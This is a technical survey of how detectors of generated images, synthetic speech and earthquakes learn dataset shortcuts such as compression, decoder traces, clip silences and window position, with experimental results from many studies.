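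## Giving real and generated images the same processing, and what detectors learned next

Saving all test images in one format makes a comparison of detectors fairer but doesn't change what the detectors have already learned. An early remedy changed the training images instead. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and images from a single GAN, randomly blurring and compressing both. The detector also recognized images from other generators, which the paper attributed to fingerprints that such generators leave.

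Random compression weakens the link between compression and the label, because both classes now include images at many quality levels. But it can't undo the extra compression the photographs have already had, or remove differences in size and content.

Augmentation can also introduce a cue that separates real images from generated ones. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, examined a detector that Riccardo Corvi and others had published in 2022. Its training combined blur and compression with random crops resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The generated images were already 256 pixels square, so resizing never shrank a crop from them. Many of the photographs were larger. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a crop covering 8% of the area is about 157 pixels across and must be enlarged, but a crop of the whole picture must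 be shrunk. Traces of shrinking therefore appeared only in real images.

Rajan and colleagues tested whether the detector used this cue by resizing 500 photographs and 500 generated images, all originally 512 pixels square, to sizes between 128 and 1,024 pixels. Even slight shrinking sharply lowered the detector's scores for generated images, and enlarging photographs made it rate them as more likely to be generated.

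### Making each fake from a real photograph

Paired training avoids such differences by making each fake from a real photograph. AlignedForensics, the method of Rajan and colleagues, uses the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, a generator that works on compressed pictures. The encoder E turns a photograph x into a small grid of numbers, and the decoder D turns the grid back into pixels, without any generation in between. The copy, D(E(x)), looks almost identical to the photograph and has the same size. The detector learns to tell photographs from their copies. One version of the method also puts each photograph and its copy through training together and applies the same random changes to both, including the crop.

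The decoder produces every picture from such a generator, so a detector that has learned the decoder's traces should recognize fully generated pictures too. With 179,257 photographs and as many copies, the version with shared crops detected at least 99% of the images from each of six groups of latent diffusion models. After random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes, it detected 76.4% of the images from the generator Playground, compared with 24.3% for the 2022 detector. Resizing also affected its scores much less.

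The content of the training photographs mattered surprisingly little. Rajan and colleagues trained another detector on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, paired with autoencoder copies of the same patterns. It caught at least 98% of the unprocessed generated images in every group, although its training included no photographs or fully generated images. But it classified only 85% of real photographs correctly, so it had not learned how much they vary.

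Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) use more of the generator in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. Their method, B-Free, makes fakes with an inpainting model, which normally fills a marked region of a picture with new content. If the region is empty, the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. B-Free also replaces objects, either with another of the same category or with something different. Each of these fakes also has a version with the original background restored. B-Free makes six fakes from each of 51,517 photographs, for a total of 309,102.

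An experiment with different kinds of fakes shows what pairing contributed. All the detectors had the same random blur and compression in training. The table gives AUC and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on generated images, over ten test sets:

| Fakes used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
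| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated pictures | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated pictures and same-category replacements | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, plus different-category replacements | 0.990 | 95.2% |

Training on autoencoder copies instead of text-generated fakes raised accuracy by almost 19 points but AUC by only 0.011. The detector trained on text-generated fakes already ranked generated images above real ones nearly as reliably, but more of its scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. Replacing objects then raised both measures, even though it made the content of the two classes less alike. The accuracy of the best detector in this experiment therefore did not depend on the two classes having identical content.

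### Matching the fine detail as well

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that autoencoder copies still differ from the original photographs in fine detail. The copies had more energy in the finest patterns, probably because JPEG compression had removed those patterns from the photographs and the decoder filled them in again. A published detector called SAFE flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer once the researchers erased the finest patterns.

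Their method, DDA, starts with an autoencoder copy and rewrites both pictures as weighted sums of cosine patterns, as JPEG does. It replaces the copy's weights for the fine patterns with those of the photograph, then blends the two pictures:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_copy,

where r is a random fraction that differs from image to image. The blended picture counts as generated. SAFE flagged only about 0.5% of copies that had the photograph's own fine detail.

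This replacement probably removes some genuine traces of the decoder along with the effects of compression, but it still improved detection. When Chen and colleagues trained the same network on DDA images instead of plain copies, its balanced accuracy rose from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, whose generated images were compressed like the photographs. On Chameleon, a collection of images from the web, it rose from 62.8% to 74.3%.

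| Method | What it equalizes | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| AlignedForensics | Content, size and, in one version, the random crop | Compression traces and fine detail |
| B-Free | Size and most of the content | Compression traces in regenerated areas, some replaced objects |
| DDA | Content, size and fine detail | Coarser traces of one particular decoder |

Rajan and colleagues found an example of the compression problem in their own method. Some of their training photographs had once been saved in the compressed WebP format, which left traces that the generated copies lacked. The detector learned to associate those traces with real photographs, so it scored generated images as less likely to be generated when they were saved with stronger WebP compression. The detector trained on abstract patterns was much less sensitive to this compression because those patterns had never been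 WebP files.

Matching the processing of real and generated images can only remove differences that somebody has thought of. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors still learn unknown shortcuts. Their evidence is that their network's training error collapses within about 100 steps. This is weak evidence, because the error would fall just as quickly if the generator's own traces were easy to learn.

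### Blurred photographs as counterexamples

An autoencoder copy can also be smoother than the photograph. This is consistent with the finding about fine detail if the decoder removes texture and camera noise but adds faint patterns at the finest scale, where JPEG compression had left almost nothing. In either case, the amount of detail predicts the label in training, so a detector may flag any soft photograph as generated.

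Pandey therefore gave the detector three versions of each training photograph: the original, labelled real; its autoencoder copy, labelled generated; and a blurred version, also labelled real. He set the blur strength so that the blurred version and the copy had the same average squared pixel difference from the original. He saved all three as JPEGs at the same randomly chosen quality, so the detector could not infer the label from compression.

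When trained without the blurred photographs, the detector caught 92.8% of GenImage's fakes, up from 87.5% with them. But it also wrongly flagged 29.8% of slightly blurred real photographs, up from 5.0%. For a second detector, which compares each image with a new copy made by an autoencoder, leaving them out raised that error rate from 4.0% to 39.9%. A test set without blurred photographs would have made the detectors trained without them look better.

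### Restoring the pixels outside an edit

A detector can learn a decoder's traces without being able to tell which part of a picture is generated. When a latent diffusion model replaces a person's glasses, its decoder redraws the whole picture, not just the glasses. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors rely on the resulting changes outside the edited area.

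Their test, Inpainting Exchange, keeps the generated pixels inside the edited region and puts the original photograph's pixels back everywhere else. The edit itself stays exactly as it was. They prepared 30,000 sets of three images (the photograph, the ordinary edit and the exchanged edit) and saved all of them as JPEGs in the same way. These are the accuracies on equal numbers of real and edited images, where guessing would give 50%:

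| Detector | Ordinary edits | Original pixels restored |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Corvi and others | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |

Almost all the new errors were missed edits. DDA caught 97.9% of the ordinary edits but only 19.5% of the exchanged ones. B-Free did best, which fits its training on fakes with restored backgrounds. However, its accuracy was only 56% when the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture.

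Most edits were small, with a median of about 4% of the picture, so restoring the rest leaves a detector with little to go on. That can't explain how the detectors recognized the ordinary edits, however, because the generated pixels were identical in both versions. To find out what they had responded to, Nebioglu and colleagues changed the edited region and the background separately and gave the results to the detector by Corvi and others:

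| Image | Share flagged as generated |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91% |
| Ordinary edit | 89% |
| Ordinary edit with the original pixels put back inside the edited region | 88% |
| Ordinary edit with the original pixels put back outside it | 11% |

Removing all the generated content hardly changed the share of images flagged, but removing the decoder's changes to the background brought it close to the share for untouched photographs. Edits by RePaint, an inpainting method that works directly on pixels and preserves the background, were flagged only 10% of the time.

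Ordinary software produces such images too, since Photoshop's Generative Fill and other common tools can restore the original background. On images from some of these tools, the accuracy of B-Free and of the detector by Corvi and others was within 1 to 3 points of the Inpainting Exchange result.

Training on exchanged images helped only partly. The best of four networks reached 75.3% on new exchanged images. In another experiment, a network trained on equal numbers of ordinary and exchanged edits reached 88.8% on ordinary edits and 69.4% on exchanged ones. No training mixture exceeded 58.6% on exchanged edits from an inpainting model not used in training. People also found the edits difficult. In a study, 153 participants recognized 63.8% of ordinary edits and 56.2% of exchanged ones.

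### A different decoder, or one more resize

The decoder still matters when the whole picture is generated and there is no background to restore. Pandey compared eight autoencoders on Synthbuster, a collection of images from nine generators, and showed that his test of encoding and decoding an image again needs the generator's exact decoder. The test caught 99% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with the original decoder, but 26% with a later version that was fine-tuned from it and used with the same encoder.

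The most striking case was SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder that Pandey had expected to match detected only 7% of SDXL's images. He then found that the official download contains two versions of the autoencoder, with only slightly different parameters, and the other version detected 100%. He found this explanation after his prediction had failed, so it was not an independent test of the theory, but a jump from 7% to 100% on the same images is hard to attribute to chance.

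Trained detectors depend less on one exact decoder, but they have similar limits. The best AlignedForensics detector caught only 25.9% of images from FLUX, whose autoencoder stores 16 numbers at each position instead of the usual four. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared training on autoencoder copies with training on copies from SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to degraded pictures. The detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on diffusion images, and the one trained on SRGAN copies did better on GAN images. Training one detector on both kinds of copy did not reliably combine these strengths, so the researchers trained two and merged their features.

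Processing after generation also weakens the traces, which is why a mild blur or one resize with compression lowered the scores of Pandey's two trained detectors so much. Even after he reset the threshold on real photographs processed in the same way, resizing still lowered the score by 19.0 points for the detector that compares each image with a copy and by 22.5 points for the one that reads the image alone. SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 photographs and as many images from Stable Diffusion, lost at most about 8 points from blur or resizing.

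The blurred counterexamples teach a detector that blur belongs to real photographs, which could help a blurred fake pass as real. They are not the whole cause of this tendency, because Pandey also saw it in a score that involved no training.

The early remedy of randomly resizing and compressing images during training recovered part of the loss in these controlled tests. But it did not improve detection on Chameleon, and it roughly doubled the share of resized real photographs that the detector wrongly flagged as generated.

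### A benchmark that image width can solve

Pandey noticed that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only 1 of its 11,170 generated images is. Chameleon had seemed a realistic test because its images come from the web. A rule that labels every other width "generated" catches 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms, without using the pixels at all. The real images may be previews that a website had saved at a fixed width. Compression does little to distinguish real images from generated ones, since nearly all the files are JPEGs of quality 75.

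To remove the cue, Pandey matched each fake to a randomly chosen real image. He cropped the fake to the real image's proportions, resized it to the same width and height, and saved it at quality 75. SimLBR's detection rate fell from 84.0% to 75.8%.

It would be easy to conclude that 8.2 points of its score came from the shortcut. But the matched fakes had also gone through an extra resize and an extra compression, which can lower detection by themselves. Pandey therefore made a processing-only control, in which each fake gets the same resize factor and the same compression but keeps its own proportions and full content. The difference between the original set and the control estimates the cost of processing, and the difference between the control and the matched set estimates the cost of losing the shortcut:

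| Chameleon's generated images | SimLBR | Pandey's detector with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 49.2% |
| Processing-only control | 78.2% | 38.2% |
| Size-matched | 75.8% | 37.6% |

Processing explains most of the loss for both. Across the detectors he tested, processing lowered scores by 5 to 11 points, while removing the shortcut lowered them by at most 4 and slightly raised one detector's score. The detectors resize or crop every image to a fixed square, so they can infer the original width only from traces of resizing. A detector that read the file's dimensions could make full use of the width.

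The separation isn't perfect. Matching also cropped away about a third of the typical fake, and the calculation counts the effect of that cropping as part of the shortcut. Most fakes are also probably taller in proportion than their real partners, and these come out exactly 500 pixels wide in the control too. The control then keeps mainly the difference in height and proportions, so some of the loss attributed to processing could come from removing the width cue.

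Resizing on the web also helps explain why Pandey's detectors did so poorly on Chameleon. The detector with copies caught 75% of the fakes whose width and height were both multiples of 64, as is usual for images straight from a generator. It caught only 42% of those whose sides were not multiples of 8, which somebody had almost certainly resized. For SimLBR, the difference was small (87% and 83%).

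### Two fair ways to match sizes, two different winners

Each generated image in Synthbuster comes from a description of a particular photograph, so the two can be paired. But the photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, while the generated images range from 256 by 256 to 2,688 by 1,536 pixels. Pandey made each photograph the same size as its generated partner in two ways. Shrinking the photograph keeps the scene but leaves traces of resizing. Cropping it to the middle leaves the pixels untouched but shows only a small part of the scene.

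His image-only detector caught 84.5% of the fakes when the photographs were shrunk, 4.4 points more than SimLBR, but only 68.2% when they were cropped, 9.7 points fewer than SimLBR. The generated images and the detectors were the same in both comparisons, but changing the photographs also changed the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%. SimLBR's result changed by only 2.4 points.

The sensitivity came from reading features from the middle layers of DINOv3, where the decoder's trace is strongest. An earlier version of the detector that read the final layer caught 85.7% with shrunken photographs and 86.3% with cropped ones, but did worse on GenImage. Neither way of matching is neutral, so a result that holds under only one of them is weak evidence about which detector is better.

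### Is the decoder's trace a shortcut?

The trace left by a decoder is better evidence that a picture was generated than its file format is. Stable Diffusion can't produce a picture without its decoder, whereas somebody chooses afterwards to save the picture as a PNG. A detector should find the trace if its task is to tell whether a whole, unprocessed picture came from a known generator.

It becomes a shortcut when the task is to detect whether somebody changed a photograph's content. In the Inpainting Exchange experiment, unedited photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder were flagged 91% of the time, while most edits with restored backgrounds were missed. Paired training can cause this confusion because it labels a faithful copy of a real photograph "generated". The detector may then correctly identify that a decoder has redrawn a picture, but this does not establish whether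 the picture shows something that never happened.

The two questions could have different answers more often as cameras and editing programs use neural networks to improve ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues already noticed patterns like those of generated images in some smartphone photographs, probably because the phones had enhanced them with AI.

Detectors differ in how much they use the trace. When Pandey passed 1,000 real photographs through an autoencoder, his image-only detector flagged 97.6% of the copies and SimLBR flagged 24.9%. Detectors also differ enough in their errors that combining them helps. Summing the scores of SimLBR and Pandey's detector with copies raised the share of fakes caught from 85.3% to 91.5% on GenImage, and from 84.0% to 87.1% on Chameleon, where the detector with copies caught fewer than half on its own.

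## Detectors of synthetic speech that learned the length of silences

Detectors of synthetic speech have had the same problem as detectors of generated images. In the dataset most of them learned from, real recordings began and ended with longer silences than fake ones, so a detector could do well by measuring those silences.

Most fake speech is made with text-to-speech software, which reads out a text in a chosen voice, or voice conversion software, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) mentions that fraudsters used a synthetic voice to cheat a chief executive out of $243,000.

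ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting synthetic speech. The 2019 edition attracted 62 teams, according to Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *ASVspoof 2019*, and researchers still train on its data. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, count 2,580 real and 22,800 fake clips in the training set for synthetic speech. The fakes come from six programs, called attacks, and the development set, used for tuning, has fakes from the same six. The test set has 7,355 real clips and 63,882 fakes from thirteen attacks, eleven of which are not in the training set.

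### How a clip reaches the detector

Clips differ in length, but many networks need inputs of a fixed length. AASIST, a widely used detector, takes four seconds of audio. It repeats shorter clips until they are long enough and takes a four-second segment from a random point in longer ones. Other detectors always keep the first few seconds, or pad short clips with zeros. These choices affect how much silence the network receives. Keeping the start preserves the opening silence, a random cut often removes it, and padding with zeros adds silence that wasn't in the original clip.

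Some teams also trim the silence from both ends of each clip. The software compares each short stretch of audio with the loudest one. At a common threshold of 40 decibels, a stretch counts as silent if its power is less than a ten-thousandth of the loudest stretch's.

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that the share of fake clips it accepts equals the share of real clips it rejects. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

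### A detector that knew only one number

Müller and colleagues noticed that silences at the start and end were much longer in real clips than in most fakes. Elabid and Arar later measured the median opening silence in the test set at 0.77 seconds for real clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

To find out how much this reveals, Müller and colleagues trained a small network on a single number per clip, the length of the opening silence. Its equal error rate on the test set was 15.1%. They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself, with the clips prepared in different ways:

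| Network | Whole clips | Random 2.4-second pieces | Whole clips, ends trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three did worse than the network that was given only one number. The random pieces also contain less speech, which could account for some of the errors in that column, but trimming the ends removes very little speech.

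An LSTM trained on whole clips saw its error rise from 7.4% to 35.3% when silence was trimmed from the test clips. Giving the networks the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve them, presumably because they were already extracting it from the audio.

### The opposite rule for replayed speech

Two years earlier, *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Chettri, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) had reported a similar cue in the other half of the same competition. The fakes there were simulated replays, which imitated an attacker playing a recording of the victim through a loudspeaker. One of the paper's networks had an equal error rate of 10.8% when given the first four seconds of each clip, but 6.0% when given the last four.

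The fake clips tended to end with more silence, made up of samples with a value of exactly zero. A microphone in a room picks up some noise, so software had probably added these zeros. Removing them from the test clips raised the network's error from 6.0% to 19.8%. Removing them from the training clips too brought it down to 12.9%, so about half of the increase came from the mismatch between training and test clips. When trained without the zeros, the network could use other evidence, but not enough to make up for their loss.

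Long silences therefore pointed to a real clip in one half of the competition and to a fake in the other.

### Retraining does not restore the accuracy

If silence had merely distracted the networks from better evidence, retraining without it should have repaired them. Image detectors did improve when Grommelt and colleagues removed the cues of format and size. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, tried the equivalent with three speech detectors, removing the pauses between words as well as the silence at the ends:

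| Detector | Silence kept | Removed from test clips only | Removed from training and test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 23.8% | 21.0% |

Retraining helped AASIST with familiar attacks. Removing the silence from the test clips raised its error on the development set from 0.5% to 5.5%, and retraining brought it back down to 1.3%. Only some of the new attacks were a problem. AASIST's error stayed at or below 0.1% for one text-to-speech attack, but rose from 1.2% to 45.6%, close to guessing, for another, which was built on the high-quality speech model Tacotron 2.

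Removing silence may itself damage the speech, because it joins pieces that were not adjacent and can clip quiet consonants. With a coarser silence detector, which left more silence in the clips, the retrained SENet's error was 8.7% instead of 20.1%. Either the remaining silence still helped, or the cutting had damaged the speech less.

### An accident of the dataset or a flaw in the generators

The silences in these results could be an accident of how people prepared the dataset, or speech generators could actually produce silence badly, in which case a detector is right to use it. Zhang and colleagues found support for both explanations by separating the amount of silence from its content.

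The measure of silence is the share of a clip's short time frames that are silent, which averages about 0.4 in real clips. As a detector on its own, this share had an equal error rate below 8% for every text-to-speech attack in the test set but 46% to 47% for the voice conversion attacks. Text-to-speech software starts from a text, which contains no silence before the first word, and its developers usually trim silence from the recordings they train it on. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its timing.

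The content of a silence is what can be heard in it, such as breathing, lip movements and faint background noise. Generators often leave these sounds out or distort them. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues blanked out all the speech and trained SENet on the silences alone. Its equal error rate was 6.2% overall and also 6.2% on one voice conversion attack, for which using only the amount of silence had given 46.3%. The positions of the pauses may have helped, but the amount of silence alone clearly could not explain the result on that attack.

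They also did the reverse, replacing every silence with zeros so that its length and position stayed the same but its content was gone. This separates the two readings better than trimming, which removes length and content together:

| Detector | Unchanged | Silence replaced with zeros | Silence cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.1% | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| LCNN | 6.8% | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| AASIST | 1.6% | 2.5% | 21.0% |

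In all three columns, the detectors were trained and tested on clips prepared in the same way. Without the content of the silences, detectors did at most 2.3 points worse, and LCNN improved. When the length and position of the silences were lost too, the drop was much larger. Cutting the clips may have caused some of that drop, but the detectors evidently got more information from the length of the silences than from their content.

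The amount of silence is also the part that depends most on human choices. Tacotron 2 clips in another dataset had about as much silence as real speech, unlike those in ASVspoof. An attacker can change the amount too. When Zhang and colleagues attached silences from real training clips to both ends of the fakes, SENet's error rose from 1.1% to 23.1% and AASIST's from 1.6% to 15.9%. When they attached white noise instead, SENet's error rose only to 2.9% but AASIST's rose to 12.6%, so SENet was much more sensitive to the content of the added silence.

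Müller and colleagues would therefore keep silence in datasets but match the distribution of its length across real and fake clips. Their view depends on when a trace counts as legitimate evidence, a question that arises for every kind of classifier.

### Trimmed clips hidden in a competition

The organizers of the 2021 competition tested this without telling the participants. They removed all stretches without speech from some of the clips they sent out, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021*. The top systems had equal error rates below 10% on ordinary clips from the same source, but above 20% on the clips without those stretches. Text-to-speech attacks caused more of the increase than voice conversion did.

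The organizers then tested four standard detectors to see which silences mattered. RawNet2's error on speech sent over telephone networks was 9.5% with all silences in place, 7.8% without the pauses between words, and 35.0% without the silences at the start and end of each recording. The other three detectors showed the same pattern. Removing the pauses between words did not increase the error, which counts against the idea that these detectors had mainly learned how badly generators handle pauses in speech.

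The top systems also did worse on the hidden clips of replayed speech, although replaying a recording doesn't change the length of its silences. These silences may have contained useful evidence, such as traces of the room or the loudspeaker.

Liu and colleagues also found signs that the shortcut does harm outside its own dataset. Part of the 2021 test combined clips from ASVspoof 2019 with clips from two voice conversion competitions. The winning system had trouble recognizing real speech from the competitions as real. Its error was 23.4% and 17.0% when the real clips came from those two collections, but at most 0.6% when they came from ASVspoof 2019, whatever the source of the fakes.

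The collections also differ in how much silence they contain. The share of silence in a clip separates real ASVspoof speech from real speech in the other two collections with equal error rates of 11.9% and 14.0%. A detector that had learned to expect ASVspoof's long silences in real speech would therefore tend to classify real speech from the other collections as fake. The collections have different speakers and recording conditions too, so silence may not be the only cause of such mistakes.

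### Whether the best layers stay the best

Many newer detectors use an encoder trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The encoder processes a clip in layers, and researchers compare the layers to find where it represents the difference between real and fake speech. If the length of silences also distinguishes real from fake clips in the test data, the comparison may partly rank the layers by how useful they are for measuring silence.

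Elabid and Arar examined this with WavLM Base, a 12-layer encoder. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, with and without trimming the ends of the clips at 40 decibels. They avoided padding clips with zeros because WavLM rescales its signals using averages over the whole input, including the zeros. Padding short clips to four seconds changed the features at layer 4 by 31% of their size on average, and by 44% after trimming, since trimmed clips are shorter and need more padding.

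Trimming raised the error on the ASVspoof test set at every layer. To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, and a value of 0.58 means that 52 pairs kept their order and 14 switched. Layer 5 remained the best. Layer 1 fell from sixth place to last, as its error rose from 3.2% to 16.0%, and layer 2 fell from fifth to tenth. The length of the opening silence could be predicted about equally well from every layer, so extra information about it does not explain why the early layers fell. They may have contained less other evidence to use.

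Trimming at 40 decibels does not remove the cue completely. A brief noise before the first word can stop the trimming, leaving the pause after it in the clip. A classifier that measured only the remaining silence still reached error rates of 33% to 36%. Stricter thresholds produced rankings that agreed less with the original, with τ between 0.36 and 0.48, and layer 6 replaced layer 5 as the best in three of four comparisons. But the strictest threshold removed a median of 54% of the audio from real clips, probably including some quiet speech.

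### Silence in recordings from the internet

Elabid and Arar also tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 real and fake recordings of public figures. The silence cue runs the other way there: the median opening silence is zero for real clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier trained only on ASVspoof's silences had an error of 18.8% on ASVspoof but 49.2% on In-the-Wild. These are the error rates for layer 4 with each combination of trimmed and untrimmed clips:

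| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

Trimming the silences makes the classifier look worse on ASVspoof but seems to improve it on In-the-Wild. The improvement at layer 4 is small enough that the choice of speakers could explain it. Across all layers and two ways of averaging the features over time, the improvement was statistically clear in 11 of 24 cases. The error on In-the-Wild stays above 15% even after trimming, so the silence shortcut is not the main reason these classifiers do poorly there.

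The trimmed classifiers did much better on ASVspoof than the retrained detectors in the 2023 study. Their audio kept the pauses between words, and their encoder had been trained on 960 hours of other speech. Either could explain the difference. Trimming still raised errors most on the Tacotron 2 attack that had defeated AASIST, to between 20% and 29%.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, compared the two collections using the activity of individual neurons in two other encoders, XLS-R and HuBERT. They represented the average difference in activity between real and fake speech as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron, and did the same for the difference between silence and speech. They then calculated how much of the first direction lies along the second. Because each comparison has only two groups, this share is the squared cosine of the angle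 between the directions. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide.

Before XLS-R and HuBERT were trained to detect fakes, the share was 13% to 14% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set and 0.3% to 0.5% on In-the-Wild, so the contrast reflects a difference between the collections. Training on ASVspoof 2019 roughly doubled the share on its test set, to 30% for XLS-R and 28% for HuBERT. A version of XLS-R trained on a large and varied collection of fakes still had a share of 22%. These figures measure overlap, not how many decisions depend on silence, and some of the overlap may come from other properties that vary with silence.

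The most recent competition data, described in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), use crowdsourced recordings of more than 4,000 speakers instead of recordings of about 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber. After training on these data, the share for silence on the 2019 test set was about 19% for both encoders, well below the share after training on the 2019 data. But clip length may be a similar cue in the new training set. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) found that the real clips in that set are spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while the fakes cluster around 11 seconds. Most classes in the development set have similar lengths, so a detector that relied on length would lose that cue there.

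Some researchers now train on the new data and test on the trimmed clips from 2021, as in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026). This test can expose a detector that relies on silence, but it is not designed to catch one that has learned clip length.

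## Earthquake and gravitational-wave detectors trained on fixed windows

A seismometer records ground motion continuously. Classifiers for such recordings usually train on short windows that people have cut out and labelled, but in deployment they have to process a continuous stream. The way people cut the windows can make the training data differ from the stream in where the signal lies in the window, how common signals are, and what the noise is like.

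An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shake the rock sideways and travel more slowly. Seismologists locate an earthquake from the times these waves reach several stations. Finding those times is called phase picking, and each chosen time is a pick. The traditional automatic method, STA/LTA, divides the average amplitude over a short recent stretch by the average over a longer one and reports a detection when the ratio passes a threshold.

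### Four seconds around each arrival

Ross, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Seismic Phase Detection with Deep Learning*, trained an early neural network for this task on 4.5 million four-second windows from southern California, with 1.5 million each for P waves, S waves and noise. Each P or S window had the analyst's pick exactly in the middle, and each noise window ended one second before a P pick. The network correctly classified 99% of the windows held out from training.

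To use the network on a continuous stream, the researchers moved the four-second window forward a tenth of a second at a time, which gives 864,000 windows a day for a single station. An arrival appears in about 40 of these windows but is near the middle of only a few. Most windows in a stream contain no arrival, whereas two thirds of the training windows contained one. Streams also include noise that was rare in the training windows, such as passing vehicles, calibration pulses and electrical spikes, and Ross and colleagues warned that such signals could cause false detections.

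The fixed position did less harm than one might expect, because every arrival falls in the middle of some window. When a window contains two waves, the network tends to choose the class of the wave nearer the middle. *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone* (2019) deliberately uses a fixed position. Its training windows all start five seconds before the pick, so the score should peak when an arrival is five seconds into the window. The program slides the window in small steps and uses the peak score to find the arrival time.

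Ross and colleagues tested their network on the first day of a swarm of small earthquakes at Bombay Beach, California, in 2016. It detected nearly 1,000 earthquakes in 12 hours, about ten times as many as the official catalogue lists. Strong signals from nearby vehicles did not trigger it. S-wave detections regularly followed P-wave detections at plausible intervals, which suggests that most of the earthquakes were real. But the swarm was an easy test of false alarms, because there was an earthquake every 43 seconds. In another test, the network found the P wave of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Japan at every station within 100 kilometres, although it had never trained on Japanese data or on such a large earthquake.

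### From an error rate to false alarms per day

Suppose a detector checks one window per second, without overlap, and wrongly flags 0.1% of noise windows. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it raises about 86 false alarms a day.

The usual test would not reveal this problem. The share of detections that are correct, called precision, is

precision = rE / (rE + fN),

where E is the number of windows with an earthquake, N the number with only noise, r the share of earthquakes the detector finds, and f its false-positive rate. Let r be 97%. On a test set with 1,000 windows of each kind, the detector makes 970 correct detections and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. At a station that records ten earthquakes a day, it makes about ten correct detections and 86 false ones, a precision of 10%. The detector is the same in both cases.

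A detector that classifies one window per second must flag no more than one noise window in 86,400 to raise only one false alarm a day. A small test set can't confirm a rate that low. If a detector makes no errors on n independent noise windows, one can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in 86,400 therefore takes about 259,000 windows without an error, or three days of recording.

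Class balance also changes the meaning of the score. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of earthquake and noise windows gives a window a score of 0.98, and that this is an accurate probability for balanced data. The odds of an earthquake are then 49 to 1. In a stream with 1,000 noise windows for every earthquake window, the same score corresponds to odds of 49 to 1,000, or a probability of about 5%.

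*Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Earthquake Detection* (2018) found something close to this with real recordings from around the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. It tested two detectors, WEASEL and ConvNetQuake, that had trained on 3,585 catalogued earthquakes and on randomly chosen noise:

| Result | WEASEL | ConvNetQuake |
|---|---|---|
| Noise windows correctly rejected | 98.6% | 92.2% |
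| New earthquakes from the catalogue found | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Earthquakes missing from the catalogue found | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Detections that were false, by manual inspection | 90% | 90% |

The last row is based on 100 randomly chosen detections and has a margin of error of about 6 points. The training data included copies of the earthquakes shifted within the window, so a fixed position is unlikely to have caused the false detections. Class balance alone could explain them, because with WEASEL's error rates, 90% of detections are false once there are about 580 noise windows for each earthquake window.

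The same paper's main method searches for pairs of similar signals and requires no labels. It made 5,048 detections in a decade of data, of which only about 8% were false. The comparison is not like-for-like, because this method accepted a detection only if several stations recorded it.

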